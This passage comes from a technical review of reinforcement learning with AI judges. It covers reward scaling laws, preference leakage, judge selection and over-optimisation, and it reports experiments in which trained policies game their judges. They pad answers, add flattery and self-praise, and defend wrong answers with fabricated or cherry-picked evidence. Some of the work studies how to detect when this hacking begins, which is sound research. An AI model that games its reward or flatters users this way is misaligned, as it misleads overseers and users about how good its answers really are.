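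Clipping limits each update but not the total change over many updates, which the KL penalty is meant to limit. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y that the policy writes. If a typical answer is now e³ times as probable as it was under the starting model, the divergence is about 3. With β at 0.05, the penalty would subtract 0.15 from the reward. The penalty applies whether or not the change was an improvement, so it also limits useful learning. Liu, Yu and colleagues left it out of their main runs because they saw no better performance with it.

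Running the judge can take as much hardware as training the policy. In the same experiments, 32 A100 graphics processors trained the policy while another 32 ran the reasoning judges. Training for 1,200 steps took around 120 hours.

### Rubric scores and pairwise verdicts

A single overall score gives the policy little indication of what to improve. With rubric rewards, the judge instead scores an answer against a list of criteria, and the reward combines those scores. For a question about replacing a town's streetlights, the criteria might be that the answer estimates the cost, covers glare and cites evidence.

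*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why these rewards can stop being useful. A policy may learn to satisfy the easy or stylistic criteria first. If all eight answers to the streetlight question now give a cost and mention glare, those criteria no longer separate them. The remaining difference is in the evidence, which may be the hardest part for the judge to assess.

Pairwise verdicts don't need a consistent scale, but they require many comparisons. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees both orders. For the run of 20,000 prompts described earlier, the judge would make 560,000 comparisons in one order, against 160,000 scores if it rated each answer separately. *RewardAnything* (2025) counts 45 comparisons for a prompt with ten answers.

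A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 comparisons, as *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) notes, so eight answers need seven. It finds a winner, but half the answers lose their first match and get the same reward. Yang and colleagues therefore reshuffle the answers, repeat the tournament and add up the wins. Three tournaments take 21 comparisons. *IRPM* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of comparisons, in which the judge compares each answer with one reference answer from the group.

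Yang and colleagues compared these rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long research answers. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each training question in advance.

| Reward | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per answer | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Rubric scores | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, median of ten settings | 47.9 | 53.1 |
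| Tournament, best of ten settings | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The untrained model scored 32.1, so the model trained on overall scores had lost its entire gain by the end of the second epoch. Tournaments produced the highest score, but it was the best of ten tournament results, and the setting that scored highest after one epoch fell from 52.3 to 47.8 after two. GDPO, a method that normalises the score on each criterion separately, reached 50.7 without any pairwise verdicts. That matches the result from comparing all pairs, so it may be worth trying to make better use of rubric scores before adding pairwise comparisons.

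These scores come from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same model that supplied the training rewards. The test questions were new, but the experiment cannot distinguish better research answers from answers that suit this judge.

### When the judge and the policy are related

In self-rewarding models, one model both writes the answers and judges them. It writes several answers to a prompt, then scores them using a second prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair for DPO, and the trained model repeats the process. The developer needs no separate judge, and the model may become a better judge as it improves. But if it overrates confident answers, training will teach it to write more of them, and nothing in the loop corrects the error.

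Judges also tend to favour their own answers, as Arena's comparison with human voters found. Malik and colleagues looked for the same tendency in reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model. They collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and compared how reward models built from different language models ranked them. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Since every reward model ranked the same answers, differences in quality can't explain this. The tendency remained when they separated the reward models by training data.

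A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the inflated scores a model gets when the judge is related to the model that produced its training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, neither of them instruction-tuned, on each set of answers. The three large models judged these "students" against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

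The leakage score measures how much a student benefits from having its own teacher as judge. Suppose a student wins 62% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38% when its opponent's teacher does. The average of the two rates is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher. The score is the average of this percentage increase for the two students.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both affected pairs include Gemini. Since the students are compared with each other, one biased judge is enough to produce a high score. GPT-4o and Llama may also share a preference, which comparing them would hide.

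Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini and varied the link between the judge and the training data.

| Link between judge and training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
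| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row comes closest to training on a judge's verdicts and then evaluating with the same judge. Its leakage score is much lower than when the student copies the judge's answers, which suggests that most of the effect comes from learning how the judge writes. But this was one round of DPO with one pair of students, so it is weak evidence about a long reinforcement learning run, in which the policy receives far more feedback from the judge.

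Another experiment supports the writing-style explanation. Li, Sun and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, removing distinctive style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The judges were poor at recognising their own students' answers when asked, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises the text is therefore not a reliable check for leakage.

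Leakage also rose with the proportion of the teacher's answers in the training set, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was generally greater for subjective tasks, such as writing, than for mathematics.

### Choosing a judge for training

Testing a judge by training a model with it is expensive, so developers usually rely on a static test that compares the judge's verdicts with known labels. Frick and colleagues studied which static measures predict the result of training. They used nine reward models to label DPO pairs as described above, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set, and entered the nine copies in Chatbot Arena. People cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among the copies and three unmodified Llama models.

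The table shows two static measures on hard prompts: accuracy on individual human preferences, and rank correlation with people's ranking of 20 existing models.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1,216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1,209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1,204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1,200 |
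| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1,189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1,176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1,173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1,173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1,172 |

The starting model was rated 1,178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable gain. Across the nine reward models, the final rating correlates at 0.71 with accuracy and at −0.05 with the rank correlation. Skywork-Gemma-27B was the best of the nine at ranking existing models and the worst at choosing between individual answers, and training on its labels did not help.

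Using a judge for training reverses the advice for choosing one for a benchmark. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the project's public summary, Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be a suitable measure for judges used in training, and rank correlation for judges used in evaluation. A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out in a ranking of models, but in training the judge has to distinguish between answers that one model wrote to the same prompt, and each pair contributes its own label.

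Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the final ratings better than its average score did. They suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Their best measures had a correlation of about 0.8 with the final ratings. But they tested only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and they chose the best measures after comparing many.

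Malik and colleagues tested more reward models with RewardBench 2, in which the judge usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Its 1,865 prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling.

It was much less useful for predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of taking a group average. The table gives five of the results. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

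| Reward model's base and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, Tülu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu, Tülu data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu, Tülu data with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct, Tülu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. RewardBench 2 was able to identify the reward model with reversed labels, but an 18-point gap between the first two reward models had almost no effect on the trained policy. The Llama-based reward model had the highest static score and was the best at picking from 16 answers, yet it barely improved the policy. Two other Llama-based reward models also did poorly in PPO.

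Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different origins. They recommend that developers copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model but build it from their own policy. This conflicts somewhat with the evidence on self-preference, since a related reward model may also favour the policy's existing style. However, the gains here were mostly on tests with known answers, so they don't just reflect the reward model's preferences. A developer can also train with a related judge and evaluate the result with an unrelated one.

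Testing a judge only by its agreement with a stronger judge is no safer. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of judge, one that reasoned before scoring and one that did not, to imitate gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap in how well the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, but gpt-oss-120b gave very different scores to the policies trained with each kind.

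## Why further optimisation can lower real quality

When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, most of the early changes that raise the score also make the answers better. Later, the score keeps rising while real quality levels off and may eventually fall. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the pattern in reinforcement learning, in DPO and in selection among sampled answers.

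In some runs, real quality does not improve even at the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This is an extreme case because the researchers designed the proxy to reward style, whereas the judges that developers normally use track quality at least partly.

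### How selecting high scores selects errors

The judge's score for an answer can be written as

score = true quality + error

An answer may score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so the top-scoring answers tend to be both good and overrated. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's quality and the judge's error. Across a model's answers to one prompt, quality has a standard deviation of 1, error has a standard deviation of 0.75, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The best-scoring of 16 answers is on average 2.2 points above the mean score, with 1.4 from quality and 0.8 from error. The best-scoring of 1,000 is on average 4.1 points above the mean, with 2.6 from quality and 1.5 from error.

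Quality makes up 64% of the lead in both cases, the same as its share of the variance. The winner's curse calculation used the same fraction, but new prompts would remove the error in that case. Here the judge overrates the answers themselves, so scoring them again would not help.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this result and point out that, if all errors were of this kind, quality would always rise with the score, though the judge would exaggerate the improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a constant error does no harm, because a judge that gives every answer an extra point still ranks them correctly.

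Quality falls when the judge's largest errors are on bad answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains invented references, which lower its quality to −2 but give it a score of 5. The other answers are as before. The table shows the results when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

| n | Average score | Average quality | Chosen answers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1% |
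| 100 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | −0.2 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | −0.5 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4% |

The flaw hardly matters at first because the bad answers are rare. By n = 1,000, most samples contain at least one, and it is usually selected. Quality recovers at n = 100,000 because some honest answers now score above 5. If the judge had given the invented references a 10, quality would not have recovered.

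Optimising against an imperfect judge can affect real quality in different ways. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that quality could improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse. In the table, the share of answers with invented references stays fixed at one in a thousand. In reinforcement learning, each such answer that earns a high reward makes the next one more likely.

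### The laws for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the curve using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge, the stronger judge that stands in for the truth. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold judge's score.

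They wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes the initial improvement and b describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. In general, b was smaller for larger proxies, so optimisation could go further before quality fell. The divergence for best-of-n depends only on n:

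KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

As an invented example, take a = 1 and b = 0.25, with the gain measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

| n | KL | d | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = a / 2b, which here is 2, and its maximum is a² / 4b. It falls to zero at twice that distance, which best-of-n reaches at about 24 million answers per prompt. Nobody is likely to sample that many, and best-of-16 already achieves 90% of the maximum gain, so best-of-n is fairly safe at the sizes developers use.

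Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because the policy can keep moving for as long as training continues. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain has disappeared by d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times as far. In runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Under this law, a run whose quality peaked at step 1,000 would return to its starting quality by about step 2,700.

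Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it, so a developer can't apply a safe KL limit from best-of-n experiments to reinforcement learning. When the researchers compared the methods at the same proxy score, the curves were more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The form of the best-of-n law was chosen using values of n up to 1,000, and the law then predicted the results up to 60,000. But these experiments measure true quality with another reward model, the gold judge, which can also be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy model choosing from 10 answers picked "A sponge", which the gold judge scored at 0.48. With 100 answers, the proxy picked a passage about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a passage about potholes, which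 scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between the gold judge and what people want. They also warn that the laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the judge, which theirs could not. Today's models are far more capable, so reusing the fitted coefficients would be risky.

### The same curve with human judges

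In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested for over-optimisation with human preferences. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions and had it write pairs of answers to 10,000 more. Crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt and a simulated crowd each labelled the pairs. The simulated crowd consisted of 13 combinations of model and prompt, and the researchers reversed 25% of its labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

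They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimised against it using PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the language model on its best-of-n answers. Each source also judged the models trained on its own labels, but the simulated crowd did so without the random reversals.

As the reward increased, the win rate rose and then fell with both the crowdworkers and the simulated crowd. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate didn't fall, which Dubois and colleagues say would mislead a developer about how long to keep optimising. For example, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO with that prompt, although human judges preferred PPO.

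AlpacaFarm suggests that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is then easier to over-optimise. A single crowdworker's label disagreed with a majority of three 35% of the time, compared with 43% for a simulated crowd of 13 annotators with some labels reversed, and 10% for GPT-4. Reversing labels produced some over-optimisation even without the 13 different annotators. But this explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4 also judged the models trained on its labels, so any habit it overrated would have counted as an improvement.

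People also compared some of the trained models with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on simulated-crowd labels | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts therefore produced a model that people liked better, though the gain was about half that from human labels. Some of this gain may be due to length, since the crowdworkers preferred longer answers and training made answers longer. PPO on the simulated crowd's labels brought no measurable gain, even though the simulation ranked methods well. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking across all the systems tested, or 0.94 counting only the models the researchers had trained themselves. A simulation can therefore be useful for choosing a training method even when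 a model trained on its labels is not worth releasing.

### Over-optimisation in DPO-type methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven values of β, the setting that controls how far the policy can move. They then used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

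The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The runs with the loosest KL limits peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so over-optimisation doesn't require repeated passes over the same pairs. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so the models were not just learning to write more.

One likely reason is that widening the gap between the two answers always lowers DPO's loss, so training keeps changing the model even after it has learned to prefer the better answer. IPO instead sets a target for the gap and penalises the model for overshooting it. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or none.

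Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement learning law to GPT-4's win rates. The law's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, which they take as support for the law. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

The decline was hard to see in the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at telling better answers from worse ones was closely related to the win rate. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, similarly found that making preferred answers more probable did not reliably improve the results of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and sometimes made them worse. The same was true of widening the probability gap between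 preferred and rejected answers.

Two proposed warning signs are based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in entropy, meaning that the probability shared among those ten becomes concentrated on fewer of them. The second is a fall in their combined probability, which makes the output more random. In experiments, both signs preceded or accompanied worse performance, but a reward model scored that performance, so the signs may not predict human judgments.

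### A 2026 test with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of preference data. Their gold judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3. They trained proxies, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 of its labels and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

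In theory, if K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the standard deviation of quality, the gain can be no larger than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For small K, the limit grows with √K, much like the initial rise in the earlier laws. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit, because the labels contain no more information to use. More data raises the limit slowly, from 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons to 5.4σ with a million when p = 1.

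Consistent with this, the highest gold score that each proxy reached in the experiments grew roughly with √(log M), which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The number of prompts grew along with the number of comparisons, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

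This is good evidence that the amount of preference data limits useful optimisation in newer models too. It is weaker evidence for the older formulas, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the decline after it. They used no human labels and trained no policies. For reinforcement learning, they reweighted sampled answers to approximate an ideal policy's output, but a real policy may find answers that the starting model would almost never write. They also optimised against reward models trained on labels, and a general model that scores answers from a prompt may behave differently.

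### Correlation under the starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain over-optimisation as the breakdown of a correlation. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with true quality is positive over the starting policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy with lower true quality than the starting policy.

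One example is a traffic simulation in which self-driving cars try to keep traffic moving. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But a policy trained to maximise speed learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway went faster while those on the ramps didn't move. The proxy failed because the original correlation came from human driving, which hardly ever includes this behaviour.

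They also prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² also measures how far the policy has moved, but it penalises originally rare answers much more heavily than KL does. The term after the minus sign is the most the policy could have gained from the part of the judge's score unrelated to quality. If the proxy gain is larger than that, some of it must be a real improvement in quality.

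For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). If the scores are normally distributed, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if r exceeds 0.42 for best-of-4, 0.76 for best-of-16, 0.93 for best-of-100 and 0.99 for best-of-1,000. A judge that picks the better of two answers 75% of the time has an r of about 0.71 if quality is also normally distributed, so the guarantee covers best-of-4 but not best-of-16. However, the theorem allows for the worst possible errors, so quality may well keep improving at values of n that the guarantee doesn't cover.

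The judge's rankings have to correlate with real quality among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, and a correlation with Chatbot Arena across different models does not establish this.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a larger reward model provided the scores treated as true. The starting policy scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2. Training with a KL penalty instead raised it to 16.8, and with a χ² penalty to 16.9. Both penalty results use the best penalty strength, which a developer without the true scores could not identify so easily. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the larger reward model itself because, with enough optimisation, the policy could exploit it too.

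### Heavy-tailed error

A KL limit may not protect against a judge that occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better than that model.

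For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1 / t³. Errors above 100 then occur once in a million answers. A policy that produces them in 1% of its answers raises its average score by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Producing errors above 1,000 in 0.1% of answers also adds at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. The divergence approaches zero as the errors become larger and rarer. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 100 would be so improbable that producing it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 50.

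Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring thousands of random or model-written texts, and mostly found score distributions close to normal. They also ran an automated search for texts that one of the reward models would overrate. A model that gave the best text they found in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those reward models, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

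Many prompted judges use a fixed scale, such as 0 to 9, which limits how large a scoring error can be. A model with a low average KL can still give a few terrible answers, but those answers can't raise the average score by much.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty can raise average quality as far as one likes if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In the example of invented references, the errors were light-tailed, but the largest ones were mostly on bad answers, and quality fell as n rose from 100 to 10,000.

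Even a judge that is right on average at every level of quality may not be safe. In their counterexample, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The judge makes no errors on very good or very bad answers. On those within one point of the average, its errors have a standard deviation of 2, and it overrates as often as it underrates. About one answer in 200 is then an ordinary one that scores above 5, while fewer than one in three million really are that good. Selecting ever higher scores produces answers with a quality of about 1 and no better. (They give the limit as 0, but among ordinary answers a very high score favours those near the top of the range.)

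They think this kind of dependence explains why quality fell in the 2022 experiments even though open reward models appear to have light tails. Answers with large errors may have features that the judge scores highly but people dislike. Keeping the KL divergence small doesn't remove those features, so it can't be the only reason RLHF works as well as it does.

### When mild optimisation still helps

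Even a judge that isn't very accurate improves the model at first, as long as its scores correlate positively with quality among the policy's current answers. This is because, if training slightly raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its score, average quality changes in proportion to the covariance between score and quality.

The possible gain from optimisation depends on the judge and the model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that optimising against them achieved little. With the same reward model, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. The real quality of both policies peaked at about the same KL divergence from their starting points. A developer with a strong model and a weak judge may therefore gain little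 before quality starts to fall, and should stop early or use best-of-n with a small n.

A KL penalty also limits optimisation, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. In the same experiments, the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Once the judge's scores no longer correlate with real quality, a penalty only slows the decline in quality, and the developer needs fresh labels on the current policy's answers before training further.

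## Which flaws of the judge a model learns to exploit

The over-optimisation laws represent a judge's error as one quantity, but a real judge has many separate flaws. It may overrate long answers, confident answers and some kinds of nonsense, and it may reject certain correct answers. A model usually learns to exploit only a few of these flaws during training. If developers could predict which ones, they would know what to fix first and what to look for in the training logs.

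### Length, formatting and flattery

A preference for longer answers is the best-documented flaw. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with RLHF or DPO wrote longer answers than the fine-tuned models they started from, and longer than the answers in their training data. This is partly because the annotators who label the data choose the longer answer more often than the shorter one.

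A judge that labels pairs directly can have the same effect. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO labels from GPT-4o's verdicts with labels from a simple rule that prefers the larger model's answer. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts wrote answers about 200 characters longer. The paper suggests that the extra length is why this model scored poorly once AlpacaEval had corrected for length.

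*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes other features that reward models and judges overvalue, including lists, emojis, jargon and agreement with the user. Like length, many of these probably correlated with good answers until policies learned to add them everywhere. The paper also cites evidence that alignment training easily amplifies a bias towards formatting. Agreement with the user can do more harm than formatting, because it may confirm a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which models trained with RLHF learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated or cherry-picked. People approved of more answers, but correctness barely changed.

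Removing one bias from a reward model can create another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write right and wrong solutions to school maths problems, then pad the right ones to an average of 477 words. An older reward model favoured the padding, while some newer ones penalised it. A reward model that penalises padding may train a policy to leave out steps that the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

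The same paper argues that correcting a single bias redirects the optimisation towards others. This can happen when a reward model relies on several related cues, each of which is some evidence of quality. For example, if the reward model stops rewarding length but still rewards headings, the policy may write more headings.

### Adding one known bias to a judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody measures true quality at every step, and the judge's biases act together. It is therefore hard to say when reward hacking began or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by adding one known bias to a judge. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

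reward = clean score + α × b

One judge gives the clean score by applying the task's rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. With α at 0.5, as in the main experiments, an answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.5 receives a total reward of 1.0, more than an answer without the feature and a clean score of 0.9.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions, and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. On each dataset they tried four features: certain words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format. The clean judge has biases of its own, but when two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, its scores differed from theirs by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

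Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, where the proxy reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. Onset is the first step at which the proxy reward has moved clearly above the clean score and the feature is common among high-scoring answers. The reported onset is the step found most often across 12 combinations of thresholds.

| Dataset and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
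|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Wang and colleagues saw no reward hacking through closing phrases on VerInstruct or through the rigid format on HealthBench. They suggest that the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks, so it had little chance to learn that they raised its reward.

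The odds ratio measures whether the feature tends to accompany good answers. It divides the odds that a good answer has the feature by the odds that a bad answer has it, over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. If 5% of good answers and 9% of bad ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.53. Hacking tended to start later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues explain that if a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, so it becomes common sooner.

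The evidence for this explanation is weak. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with six runs, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time, and much of the correlation comes from the two self-praise runs. Wang and colleagues say that the relationship also holds when α is 0.3 or 1.0, but they tested those values in only two settings, and the setting with the higher odds ratio had the later onset. With α at 0.3, for example, the rigid format on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset of 316, compared with 0.79 and 133 for certain words on HealthBench.

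After onset, hacking seems to have grown faster when the policy could produce the feature more easily. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the rigid format. The rigid format was also the only feature that spread slowly, with its share taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the value of α.

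The features that policies exploited last did the most damage. Training on the clean score alone raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and 43.2 with a bonus for closing phrases, so hacking removed most of the improvement. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1, well below the untrained model's score. Self-praise also caused the largest drop in instruction following, from 31.7 to 23.7.

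### Dating the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the logs of a finished run and estimates when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones to find a habit that has become common. It then writes code to measure the habit's frequency and searches the steps in between for when that frequency rose.

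With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent's dates were wrong by 4, 5, 6, 7, 16 and 82 steps. The largest error was for the rigid format, which spread so gradually that the agent's date of 383 is still within the range of plausible onsets. On the same logs, the errors of Claude Code, a general coding agent, added up to 198 to 420 steps, depending on its model, compared with 120 for the specialised agent. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps found no hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the reward didn't help.

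The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what caused it. For the closing phrases on HealthBench, its estimate was off by only seven steps, but it described the habit as padding with commentary. The test also can't show how often the agent raises false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking.

### Predicting the first exploit

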